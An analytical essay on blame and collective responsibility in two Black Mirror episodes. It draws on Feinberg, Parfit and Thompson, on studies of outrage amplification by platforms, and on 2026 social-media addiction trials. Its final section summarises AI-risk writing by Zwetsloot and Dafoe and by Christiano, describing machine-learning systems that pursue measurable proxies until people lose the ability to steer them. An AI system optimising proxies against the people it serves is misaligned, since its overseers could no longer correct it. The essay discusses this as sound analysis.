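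Feinberg gives the example of a man who drinks at a party, drives home too fast and hits a pedestrian. Many other people drive home in the same state and avoid hitting anyone only by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* quotes a line saying that the driver "is guilty of or for more than we are", but it does not follow that he is more at fault. Bahar is in the driver's position. Somebody who wrote an equally vicious message to Powers without the hashtag contributed nothing to her death, but has little reason to feel superior to Bahar.

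Feinberg then turns to groups in which every member contributes. In his example, a man is drowning near a beach where a thousand good swimmers are relaxing, and none of them tries to save him. Feinberg says each is at fault because each had a duty to try unless enough others were already on their way. The hashtag case seems similar, with the important difference that no single player could have saved Meades by keeping quiet, whereas any one of the swimmers could have saved the drowning man.

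A bank robbery fits better, because its participants play different parts. Two men carry it out. One friend approves the plan, another lends a gun, a third drives the car and an uncle hides them afterwards. Under the common law all six are guilty, though in different degrees. An acquaintance who sees suspicious bulges in the robbers' pockets and walks on has committed no crime, but Feinberg thinks he deserves blame. To judge how much each person contributed, Feinberg would consider things like who took the initiative, how essential each task was, who had authority and who profited. Scholes ranks far above any of his players on all of these. Before the news broke, most of them had less reason for suspicion than the acquaintance did.

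In Feinberg's last kind of case, a group is at fault but its members are not. Jesse James, the American outlaw, robs a whole carriage of passengers by himself. If they had rushed him together, they would have overpowered him, though one or two might have been hurt. Nobody can blame a particular passenger for failing to be a hero. The fault lies in how the passengers were organised, or in their lack of organisation. The players of the game could also have beaten Scholes together, by not posting about Tom Pickering, but they can't use the passengers' excuse because keeping quiet would not have required any courage.

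### After the news

Paste points out that many people keep playing after the news has explained what the hashtag does. Some may not believe the reports, and others may assume the police will stop the drones in time. But a player who believes the reports now meets Parfit's condition, because he knows the rule and can see that thousands of others are posting. In Feinberg's robbery example, he is now less like the man who walked past the bank and more like the friend who lent the gun.

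If Pickering is thousands of posts ahead at half past four, the voter could still argue that his post is unnecessary. Parfit allows a similar excuse when the effect is good. A latecomer with a pint of water has no reason to pour it into a cart that he knows is full. The voter is less certain, since the lead could change in the last half hour and many others may be making the same excuse. The excuse also concerns only the result of the vote, so it doesn't excuse a person who posts because he hopes Pickering will die.

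Hashtag users are also no less to blame because many others joined in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view of Michael Zimmerman, who imagines several people pushing a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle below. He thinks that, with few exceptions, every participant is fully responsible. If they instead divided a fixed amount of blame, each could reduce their share by inviting more people to push. Zimmerman is right that a larger crowd doesn't reduce each member's blame, but his view goes too far if it puts a frightened teenager who posts once on the same level as someone who spends the day recruiting voters.

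Scholes's list identifies phones whose owners used the hashtag, whatever their reasons. It includes Bahar, who thought it was a game, along with anyone who voted for Pickering after watching the news. It also includes Nick Shelton, the police officer who named Scholes to provoke him.

### What hashtags and trending lists add

The social network gave Scholes a way to direct the players' existing anger at one person. Suppose 10,000 people each post angrily about a different person. Every target has one hostile post, so nobody stands out. Then the network shows everyone a list of the most-mentioned names, and one user in ten joins in against the name at the top. By the evening that person has about 1,000 hostile posts, without anyone needing to become angrier. The hashtag made the posts easy to count, and the list showed people whom to target.

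A company could have interfered with this by removing the hashtag or hiding the counts. Scholes might still have counted the posts himself, but fewer people would have seen the game, and those who didn't play would have stayed off his list. Melbourne Law School's reviewer reads the episode as an implicit condemnation of platforms that spread outrage for their own benefit. Any such condemnation is very indirect, since the police question the drone company at length but nobody from the social network has to explain anything.

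*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady et al., 2021) analyzed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users and found that those who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again later. Two experiments with 240 participants in total, in which the researchers controlled the feedback, supported this finding. People also copied the norms of those around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, likes and shares made less difference. A player in the episode might learn to use #DeathTo from the approval it gets, or just from seeing everyone else use it.

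Ranking matters as well as feedback. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of each feed for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person, covering the screen so they couldn't see them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

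The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the other feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet from the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of those in the other feed. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and participants felt somewhat worse about that side after reading them (0.17). People's choice of accounts does not explain the difference, because the comparison takes account of whom they followed. Participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets people said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

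In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed people's actual feeds instead of asking them to rate tweets in a survey. For ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign, they used a language model to find posts on X (formerly Twitter) that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and moved those posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 people. Moving the posts down made people feel warmer toward the other party, and moving them up made people feel colder, by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, but the experiment lasted only ten days, and the researchers did not need the company's help to run it.

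None of these experiments measured threats or violence. Feeling 2 points colder towards Republicans is far from wishing a particular Republican dead, let alone hurting one. The experiments mostly concern American politics, whereas the game's victims are a columnist, a rapper and a young woman who posed for a tasteless photograph. The experiments also tested likes and the order of posts in a feed, while Scholes relied on a hashtag and a public ranking of names. They support the more modest claim that a platform's design can increase how much anger people express and see.

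### A careless post and a murder

In the ending, Bahar receives the same punishment as people who knowingly voted for a death. A viewer could object that this treats a careless post as comparable to murder. teochewthunder thought her death excessive, and Feinberg's distinctions between participants help explain why. Scholes could reply that he punishes people only for their own acts, since everyone on the list used the hashtag. But their contributions differed greatly, and he gives them all the maximum penalty. He also told players in the rules what would happen to the target, but didn't warn them what would happen to themselves.

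*Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) asks what people may do to defend victims against somebody who would otherwise inflict a small harm on each of a large number of them. According to its abstract, the paper suggests that such a person seems liable to be killed in some cases. This conclusion does not support Scholes, because it concerns defence and he is not defending anybody. The votes are dangerous only because he acts on them, and he could have protected every future target by switching off his own game.

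Brooker can think the players did something wrong without agreeing with Scholes. *Hated in the Nation and #DeathTo* (2020), a chapter in a book on the philosophy of the series, draws on John Rawls and Hannah Arendt to examine when an online trial could be adequate. The game gives its targets no hearing, and its only sentence is death. Ordinary online shaming is less deadly, but its targets often get no hearing either.

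When an interviewer asked Brooker whether policing Twitter was the solution, he replied, "I don't know the answer!" He thought people should be more accountable, but found it hard to see how without involving the law. Since January 2024, England and Wales have had a specific offence of sending a message that threatens death or serious harm, which applies if the sender intends someone to fear that the threat will be carried out, or is reckless about it. A prosecutor might use this against someone who posted #DeathTo after the news broke. Bahar's post would be a much harder case, because she and most of her readers took it for a joke. A court would also examine one sender's message at a time, whereas much of the harm to someone like Tess Wallander came from the number of messages.

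## Who is to blame when the maker did not intend the harm

Liza Bahar's best defence is that she meant nothing by her post. Bauer and Sjoberg can say much the same about what they built, and nobody in either episode seriously doubts them. But people often blame someone who meant no harm. If a builder leaves a trench uncovered overnight and a child falls in, the neighbours will blame him even though he did not want anyone to fall in.

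A person is usually to blame for a harm he intended. He is also to blame for a harm he could have foreseen and could fairly have been expected to avoid. The expectation has to be fair because nearly every useful product does some foreseeable harm. Carmakers know that people will die in their cars next year, and we would blame them for leaving out a cheap seat belt but not simply for selling cars.

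The foresight needed for blame can be quite general. The builder can be to blame without knowing which child would fall, or even without having thought about children at all, if a sensible builder would have thought of them.

### Five characters at two moments

The table applies these conditions to each of five characters twice, once during the system's development and once during the crisis. Chris built nothing, so the table uses his glance at his phone as the earlier moment.

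| Person and moment | Harm | Meant it? | Could have foreseen it? | Could have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer, as Smithereen grew | Overuse and distraction | No | Yes, at least by the time of the dopamine targets | In part |
| Bauer, on the phone | Chris's death | No | Yes, Chris tells him | Perhaps not, though he tries |
| Sjoberg, as Granular built the ADIs | A hijacking | No | In outline | Perhaps, by refusing to add facial recognition |
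| Sjoberg, during the attacks | Further deaths | No | Yes, after Jo Powers dies | Only before he lost the fleet |
| Li, as the government set its terms | A hijacking | No | In outline | Unknown, since he may have had no say |
| Li, ordering the shutdown | The massacre | No | Yes, Parke warned him | Yes |
| Scholes, preparing the attack | All the deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scholes, during the attacks | All the deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes |
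| Chris, glancing at his phone | The crash | No | Yes | He could have ignored the phone, but not necessarily avoided the crash |
| Chris, kidnapping Jaden | Terror and danger to Jaden | He meant the terror | Yes | Yes |

Li is the most to blame of those who meant no harm. He had only minutes and was trying to save a life, but he risked far more lives than he stood to save. Suppose that leaving the drones alone would have cost one life a day for a year, or 365 lives, before somebody found a safe way to stop them. If Parke was right, the shutdown would kill 387,036 people. On those numbers, the shutdown was the better choice only if the chance that she was right was below about 1 in 1,060. Scholes might have sent the drones after the voters anyway, which would help Li's case, but Li could hardly have been 99.9% sure that Parke was wrong.

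Chris blames himself more than the table justifies. Bernard Williams, in his essay *Moral Luck* (1976), used the term "agent-regret" for what a lorry driver feels after running over a child through no fault of his own. Friends will tell the driver not to blame himself, but they would think it strange if he felt only what a bystander feels. Chris feels agent-regret, but he is also partly at fault, since he should not have looked at his phone, and he blames himself as if the crash were entirely his fault. He seems less troubled by the kidnapping, although he planned it.

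### Learning machines and many hands

In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that nobody is to blame for some harms. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because he knows what it will do and can control it. But a machine that learns keeps changing in response to what it encounters in use, and it ends up following rules that nobody wrote or can fully predict. Matthias concluded that neither the maker nor the operator can fairly be blamed for what it then does. Society must either do without learning machines or accept a responsibility gap, where harm occurs but no one seems to meet the usual conditions of blame.

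"Hated in the Nation" has no such gap, because the drones kill the people Scholes tells them to kill and the facial recognition works as the government wanted.

Smithereen comes closer, if it uses a typical recommender system. Suppose the software learns that a widower returns more often when it shows him photographs of couples, and shows him more of them. No employee decided to do this to him, but the employees know the software is designed to find whatever brings people back, and they could easily expect it to exploit grief. The owner of a dog known to bite is to blame when it bites a postman, even if he could not have predicted which postman or when. Ignorance of the details excuses a maker only when he had no reason to expect that kind of harm. Learning machines may produce more such unexpected harms as they take on more varied work, so Matthias could still be right about other cases.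 The buzz that distracted Chris didn't require any learning, because the app was following a rule an engineer had written when it notified him that somebody had liked his comment.

It would still be hard to say which engineer was to blame, or who had approved the rule. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980), which is about government, calls this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult to assign blame for it. Thompson would look at what each official contributed and whether that official had an excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. He did not accept the excuse that somebody else would have done it anyway. He also rejected the shortcuts of giving all the blame to whoever is at the top or spreading it over the whole organisation.

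Helen Nissenbaum (1996) applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its software and safety design were faulty, and its manufacturer handled complaints badly. She described three further obstacles to accountability. People accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them. Bauer does something like blaming the computer when he talks as if Smithereen had become a crack pipe by itself, though he soon mentions the department that made it one.

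Everyone at Smithereen has only a partial excuse. The engineer who wrote the notification knew nothing about the driver who would hear it. The manager had a target to meet, and Bauer had rivals who would take his users. Such harm is often called structural because it arises from incentives and competition among many actors, none of whom intends it. Each excuse reduces someone's blame, but somebody at the company knew that people could not put the app down, and somebody could have changed it. The company's emails would probably show that several people were each somewhat to blame, but outsiders who cannot see who knew what could easily conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

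### Blame for having started it

Bauer claims he is helpless, but a person who cannot stop a harm now may still be to blame for having started it. For example, the other driver in the crash may have been too drunk to steer by the time he reached Chris's car, but he was sober when he began drinking. Philosophers call this reasoning "tracing" because it traces blame back from a moment without control to an earlier choice.

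Tracing blame back to an earlier choice requires that the person could have foreseen the harm when they made that choice. Manuel Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, imagines Jeff, a teenager who sets out to become a jerk because it seems to work for other boys. Years later, as a manager, he lays off his employees cruelly and no longer notices his own cruelty. He chose his character, but at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen how it would affect people who worked for him. If Bauer founded Smithereen to help people talk to their friends, he was in much the same position, and blaming him for founding it seems unfair.

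But he made other choices afterwards. Somebody set up the department, gave it targets and kept it going, presumably for years, and Bauer was in charge. David Collingridge pointed out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to change while its effects are still hard to predict, and hard to change by the time they are clear. Whether Bauer is to blame therefore depends on whether he knew, or should have known, about the harm while the app was still easy to change. Suppose he could easily have changed it until 2012. If he learned in 2010 that it was keeping people up at night, he had two years to act and is to blame for not doing so. If he learned in 2014, he is to blame only if he should have found out sooner. "Smithereens" doesn't give these dates, but a founder who sets targets for compulsion cannot have been ignorant of it for long.

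The reply is stronger against Sjoberg. He knew from the beginning what the ADIs could see and whom they could recognise, so he cannot plead ignorance. He can plead pressure, since Granular could not build the bees without the government's money, and that reduces his blame a good deal. It would reduce it further if he had argued for better security and lost, but the viewer never learns whether he did.

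### Whether "Smithereens" lets Bauer off

A viewer may feel that "Smithereens" excuses founders. Bauer defies his own executives to help Chris, gets Hayley her password and apologises. The episode also spreads the blame to the drunk driver, Chris, the teenagers who post about the gun, the police, and everyone who glances at a notification and scrolls on. With so many people at fault, a billionaire looks no worse than a man who checks his phone at a traffic light. Annabel Jones's remark that the people behind the product are not bad gives this complaint some support.

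The speech on the phone is also a confession. Bauer admits that his staff made the app compulsive on purpose and that he has known about it. Kleinman's headline, that "Smithereens" says what Zuckerberg won't, treats the speech this way. No real chief executive would say this to a stranger while an FBI agent listened, and it would be strong evidence against him in a lawsuit. It feels like an excuse because he also claims to be helpless. A viewer can accept the admission and doubt the helplessness, as Topher Grace does.

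Andrew Scott thinks Chris can be right to blame both himself and the powerful. This fits the scene better than the complaint does, because Chris says the crash was his fault and then, in the same call, tells Bauer to consider it in the next update. One person's fault doesn't reduce another's, as with the people pushing Zimmerman's boulder.

Bauer returns to his meditation after he hears the news. On one reading this condemns him, because he knows what his app did to one man and responds by attending to his own peace of mind. He also does more or less what the strangers with their phones do, although he has far more power. But the viewer sees only his first moments after the news.

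### What the Los Angeles jury decided

K.G.M.'s lawyers made the same comparison as Bauer, calling Instagram and YouTube a "digital casino", according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). They pointed to endless feeds, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. K.G.M., who was 20 at the trial, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later. She described running to the school bathroom to check her likes, and said using them had contributed to depression and a distorted view of her body.

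Meta answered that her troubles had other sources, especially a turbulent home, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it is more like television than social media. According to its own data, she had averaged about a minute a day on its endless feed of short videos.

Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* sets out what the jurors had to decide. The right-hand column below applies the same questions to Smithereen and the crash.

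| Question | Answer for Meta and YouTube | Likely answer for Smithereen |
|---|---|---|
| Was the company negligent in designing or running the platform? | Yes | Probably |
| Was that a substantial factor in the harm? | Yes | Doubtful, given the drunk driver |
| Did it know the platform was dangerous, or likely to be, for a minor? | Yes | Bauer knew it was compulsive, but Chris was an adult |
| Did it fail to warn users adequately? | Yes | Apparently |
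| Did it act with malice, oppression or fraud? | Yes | Unclear |

The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. Nine of the 12 had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies. The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Meta's share is $4.2 million, about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue.

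Those percentages divide a bill between two companies. They are not an estimate of how much of K.G.M.'s illness the companies caused.

In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

### Why negligence needs no intent

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. A court compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person or company would have done, so a defendant can lose without having wanted to hurt anyone. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand put the comparison as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

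B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens.

Suppose it would cost Smithereen £3 million a year to hold back notifications in moving cars, and that doing so would prevent four deaths a year. If a court valued each death at £2 million, the expected loss would be £8 million a year, and omitting the precaution would be negligent, whatever Bauer intended. Juries rarely work with figures like these, but they also weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent.

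Tamsin's family would still have to show that the notification caused her death, which could be difficult. In *Meador v. Apple* (2018), families sued Apple after a Texas driver looked at a message on her iPhone and caused a fatal crash. A federal appeals court held that Texas law would not treat the phone's effect on the driver as a legal cause.

The finding of malice did not require a wish to injure, because California law also counts despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety as malice. A founder who knows about a danger and carries on regardless could therefore meet the definition even while regretting the harm.

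### New Mexico and Oakland

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case was largely about what Meta had told the public about safety. State investigators had posed as children online and recorded the sexual solicitations they received.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with the public's health, safety or other common rights. In August he ruled that it had and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. He wrote of Meta's platforms that "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", including in ways that hurt teenagers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). He compared the company to a factory whose pollution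 spreads beyond its walls. The comparison suits structural harm well, since a factory owner doesn't set out to make the smoke that comes from producing goods. Meta said it would appeal.

The states' trial opened in Oakland on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey argued on behalf of a larger group of states that Meta had designed its apps to be addictive to children and had hidden the risks. They confronted Adam Mosseri over "Take a Break", a feature Instagram had promoted as a safeguard. An internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to the National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*.

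The trial ended on 26 August without a verdict. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta denied the allegations but agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, and that the judge approved the deal within hours. For users under 18, Meta must hide the number of likes, block notifications at night and during school, and set a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift. The limit drops to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms. This condition addresses the founder's worry about rivals who keep going. By November neither YouTube nor TikTok had joined, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*.

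### The case against the lawsuits

Critics of these suits include writers at *Techdirt*, a technology policy blog, and *Reason*, a libertarian magazine. One of their main objections is that nobody can separate a feed's design from its content. They argue that people keep scrolling because of the posts, so a claim about endless scrolling is partly a claim about the posts. Section 230 of a 1996 US statute protects platforms from most liability for what users post, and the First Amendment protects choices about what to publish.

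Judges have disagreed about this objection. CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case* reports that Kuhl found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content". Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that Biedscheid decided he could not order changes to Meta's algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay. The objection is strong against claims about recommendations, which consist of choosing posts, but weaker against claims about notifications, because a phone that buzzes in a moving car is distracting whatever the message.

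The critics also doubt that a jury can identify one cause of a young person's depression, and they would leave more responsibility to parents and users. K.G.M.'s jurors only had to find a substantial factor, not a single cause, but no one can check how her childhood would have gone without Instagram. Another worry is that large companies can survive such suits, while a small forum could not afford to defend one.

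### Whether a founder answers in person

The defendants in all three trials were companies. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports that the Los Angeles jurors did not find Zuckerberg credible, but they were not deciding whether he was personally liable. In 2024 the judge in the Oakland litigation had dismissed claims against him personally, holding that controlling a company was not enough to make him liable. Thompson would agree that Zuckerberg's position alone does not make him responsible, but would want to know what he knew and did.

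*Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says, Citing $17B Deal* (Berg, 2026) reports that a shareholder sued Zuckerberg and other Meta leaders in November 2026, alleging that they had put profits ahead of protecting young users. Bauer could face a similar suit after his call with Chris, and resigning from Smithereen would not protect him from claims about the years he ran it.

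## How the episodes turn a diffuse failure into characters

A court can hold a company liable without finding one guilty person inside it, but a television drama needs characters. Smithereen's troubles come largely from the pressure to keep meeting a target, which an actor can't play. In Interview Magazine's *Black Mirror Creator Charlie Brooker on Drones, Rabbit Holes, and Broligarchy*, Brooker dealt with recommendation algorithms in a few lines, joking that a machine will radicalise a child by three in the afternoon. To turn that idea into more than an hour of television, he needs people who built the machine or want to use it, such as the founder in "Smithereens" and the murderer in "Hated in the Nation".

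### The wait for Bauer

"Smithereens" keeps Bauer off screen for more than half the episode. As Chris's call moves up through the company, the viewer expects to meet the person who makes the decisions. Hawes's direction adds to the suspense. Den of Geek's *Black Mirror Season 5 Episode 2 Review* describes how he films Chris's reactions to people on their phones in a café, after which every shot starts to look like a flashback, a hint or a false lead. A viewer could reasonably expect a revenge story with a villain at the end.

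When Bauer finally appears, he is sitting shirtless in a glass cube above a desert, with his hair in a bun. Chris Longridge, who reviewed the episode for Digital Spy, saw a religious parable in which Bauer looks like Jesus in a Renaissance painting and knows nearly everything about everyone, but "turns out to be just a guy". Bauer's late entrance makes the disappointment sharper because the viewer has had no time to get used to his weakness. The viewer and the character Chris learn at about the same time that the man in charge has little to offer.

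The telephone also suits Bauer's claim that he is helpless, because he can only talk over it. If Brooker had set the scene at Smithereen's headquarters, viewers would have wondered why Bauer didn't walk down the corridor and tell the department to stop.

Bauer has to represent many founders, and Dazed calls him an amalgamation, placing him among "accidental billionaires who preside over total chaos". He has a few minutes to convey what would have happened at a real company over years of test results, targets and board meetings. The viewer learns that people made the app compulsive on purpose and that at least one of them regrets it, but doesn't see anyone running tests or missing targets.

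Brooker also has to choose one user. Nearly half the world's population is on Smithereen, according to Den of Geek's review, so most of the harm it does would be lost sleep and wasted evenings. A drama about those would not hold many people's attention, so Brooker uses a fatal crash, which makes the harm easy to see but misrepresents what it is usually like.

"Smithereens" is better at showing what the company knows. Charles Bramesco observed in Vulture that finding out about the suspect, which takes up most of an ordinary police story, happens quickly here because the social media companies already have the information. The police have little left to do except surround the car.

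### Obvious or evasive

Reviews of "Smithereens" were mixed. Rotten Tomatoes counts 65% of 26 reviews as favourable. Most critics liked Andrew Scott's performance, which received an Emmy nomination, more than the story.

In The A.V. Club's *Black Mirror steers into a skid, with mixed results*, the reviewer enjoyed the slow mystery of "Smithereens" but was let down by the answer. The long wait gives viewers time to guess the secret, and the most obvious guess is correct. The reviewer used to resist Daniel Mallory Ortberg's joking summary of the series, "what if phones but too much", but conceded that this episode is about a man who ruins his life by checking his phone.

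Goomba Stomp's reviewer made nearly the opposite complaint, calling the episode toothless about Silicon Valley. The reviewer thought that an ending in which "everybody and nobody are responsible" avoided the subject. The two objections are compatible because "Smithereens" is blunt about the danger of looking at a phone while driving, which few viewers would dispute, but vague about the harder subject of who at the company could have done what.

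Prospect's critic thought "Smithereens" the best episode of its season and was most interested in Bauer, who seems "disturbingly normal" compared with the plain villains in charge in earlier seasons. But the critic was also suspicious of the timing. By 2019 Brooker and Jones were themselves making a hugely successful product for a technology company, and the critic wondered whether Bauer's speech about losing control of his creation was partly about them. That is a guess about their motives, and Jack Dorsey's retreat is enough to explain Bauer.

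The Outline's *Topher Grace should only play villains* is harder on Bauer. Its writer feels a little sorry for him but argues that Grace specialises in playing men who are selfish and clueless rather than malicious. In the writer's view, Bauer is one of them, because he makes an effort, fails, sighs and goes back to meditating. On this reading the episode doesn't excuse him, though viewers who expected an obvious villain may not have recognised him as one.

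The A.V. Club's reviewer also tentatively offered a more generous interpretation, in which Chris, Hayley and Bauer are all desperate for a single explanation for what happened and the episode doubts that there is one. Chris could have crashed while fiddling with the radio. This interpretation fits Hayley well, since she hopes that a password will explain a suicide, but it fits Bauer less well. He has admitted that his staff made the app hard to ignore, whereas car radio designers don't have targets for how often drivers look at the dial.

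### A detective story needs a culprit

"Hated in the Nation" is a detective story that begins with a body and works back to a person, which gives viewers the explanation that, on this reading, they don't get from "Smithereens". The A.V. Club's *Black Mirror ends its season with a solid but unremarkable thriller* found that the episode follows the standard beats of a police series almost exactly: each victim gets a few minutes on screen before dying horribly, and the detectives question suspects and follow leads until the case seems solved, just before it falls apart. Paste placed it in the "Scandi-Noir" tradition, and Brooker did have Danish series like *The Killing* in mind.

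The detective story has a large advantage over a phone call because detectives can demand answers. In "Hated in the Nation," Parke and Coulson question Sjoberg at Granular and uncover what the government wanted from the bees. Nobody in "Smithereens" interrogates the company, because the police there depend on its help. Viewers of "Hated in the Nation" therefore learn much more about who decided what, and why.

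But once the detectives have a suspect, everybody else's mistakes become background to his crime. The viewer remembers the government's bargain with Granular mainly as what let Scholes in. The owners of the social network are not suspects, so they have no role in the plot. No one investigates who let the real bees die.

Parke's testimony might have led to the questions a good public inquiry is meant to answer, about how an institution allowed a disaster and what part contracts, warnings and funding played alongside the person who did it. Brooker mostly uses the hearing to explain the plot, then leaves it to show Coulson following Scholes down a street abroad. An earlier version of the ending showed her putting a knife in her bag, which would have made it look even more like private revenge. The A.V. Club found the ending hollow because catching one man is a very small resolution to deaths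 on that scale.

The crowd is harder still to turn into characters. Scholes's list has 387,036 people, and viewers get to know two of them, Bahar and Shelton. A Damn Fine Cup (2017), a blog, describes the hashtag users as thoughtlessly cruel rather than monstrous and says the episode turns this swarm of people into killer bees. The critic Genevieve Valentine calls the episode a 90-minute bee pun. She also thinks it sets itself an impossible task, since it has to introduce Twitter as something strange and then explain its users' behaviour subtly enough for viewers to feel for them. The bees at least let the episode show a frightening, darkening sky instead of a hundred thousand dull posts. The image is misleading in one respect, because the drones follow one man's orders, while the people posting each decided for themselves.

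### Whether the story needs Scholes

Scholes hardly appears. The A.V. Club called him "a bit of a nothing" and thought this was probably deliberate, because the episode is so concerned with what people do when they are anonymous. The reviewer still considered him a mistake. *Black Mirror* usually blames social pressure rather than a single villain, and reducing online hatred to one computer genius makes it less disturbing. It also changes the moral, since death threats are wrong because of what they do to the person who reads them, even if nobody punishes the sender.

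Other critics were kinder to "Hated in the Nation". Chancellor Agard of Entertainment Weekly liked that Scholes has a personal motive, and Emily VanDerWerff of Vox suggested that he resembles Brooker, as a man with outlandish ideas who forces people to look at the dark side of technology. Noahpinion's *In which I review almost every episode of Black Mirror*, a post on an economics blog, called the episode probably the most underrated of them all, and thought the terrorist plot left room for a good point about how badly social media has damaged public discussion. The episode scores 80% on Rotten Tomatoes from 20 reviews, somewhat better than "Smithereens", but both episodes have too few reviews for the gap to mean much.

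We can test whether the story needs Scholes by removing him. Suppose instead that the security services use the ADIs to watch people who might start a riot, and that their software ranks people by how often angry posts mention them. An update then confuses the watch list with the list of pests the drones may destroy. Jo Powers, Tusk and Clara Meades could all die in much the same way, and Parke could still discover the government's secret. This would arguably be a better story about institutions, since every fault would belong to an employee with a plausible excuse.

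The ending would not work, however, because the last twist depends on a person who despises the voters and has been collecting their names. No software error would produce it. The episode would also lose the rules of the game, and therefore the scenes in which people keep using the hashtag after they know what it does. Lizzie Plaugic of The Verge found those people more interesting than Scholes and wished the episode had shown more of them.

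A viewer can also care about surveillance without caring much about Scholes. Melbourne Law School acknowledges that he is the culprit but emphasizes the arrogance of institutions that trust their own security. Almost any hijacker would serve that argument, and the story needs Scholes in particular only for the part about punishment.

### Accident, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the AI policy researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe drew a distinction that helps explain why both plots leave so much out. They observed that people usually sort AI risks into accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend, and deliberate misuse. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, so the natural remedies are more careful engineers or better security. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structure, for the ways a technology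 and its surroundings make harm likely whoever takes the last step.

One of their examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. By their account, the car's software detected the woman in time to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that oversensitive brakes would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The crash looks like a technical accident, and better engineering would have helped, but less pressure to impress would have helped too. They compare the structural approach to studying an avalanche by asking how the slope became so steep instead of what set it off.

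| Kind of risk | "Smithereens" | "Hated in the Nation" |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Chris crashes, but the app worked as its engineers intended | Very little, since the drones do what Scholes tells them |
| Misuse | Chris uses a ride app to find a hostage | Scholes's murders |
| Structure | Pressure to keep users engaged, which Bauer describes but nobody shows | The government's terms for funding the bees, and a network that gathers anger against one person |

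"Smithereens" is about a structural failure, but it centres on an accident. A flashback shows the glance at a phone that triggered the crash, while the conditions that made such a crash likely come up only in Bauer's speech. "Hated in the Nation" spends more time on the underlying conditions, but then blames the disaster on Scholes, the man who triggered it. If Coulson kills him in that street, Britain will still have to find a way to replace the bees, and a government that once insisted on facial recognition may well insist on it again.

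The categories overlap. Scholes misused the ADIs, but a decision about money made that possible, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that misuse often has structural causes.

### Systems that pursue what people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a kind of failure with no culprit and hardly any plot. Each of the essay's two parts partly resembles one of the episodes.

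The first part begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever ones work, but there is no such quick test for helping Bob decide wisely. Similarly, reducing the number of crimes people report is easier to check than preventing crime, and making people feel informed is easier than informing them. Machine learning is good at trial and error on measurable goals, so Christiano expected it to increase our power to achieve those goals faster than our power to achieve the others. As such systems take over more of the work of companies and governments, the figures keep looking good while people gradually lose the ability to steer. Anyone who tries to repair the damage then has to contend with many systems that are all very competently pursuing the wrong thing.

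Smithereen, with its targets for attention, is a small early case of the failure Christiano describes, and of Goodhart's law. But Bauer's position is easier than the one in Christiano's account. His staff understand what the dopamine targets are for and could drop them at once. Christiano worried about a time when nobody can follow the systems' reasoning well enough to say what should change. In his account, there may also be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Chris's crash is such a moment, at least for Chris and Bauer, but it would be hard to include one in a film faithful to Christiano's account.

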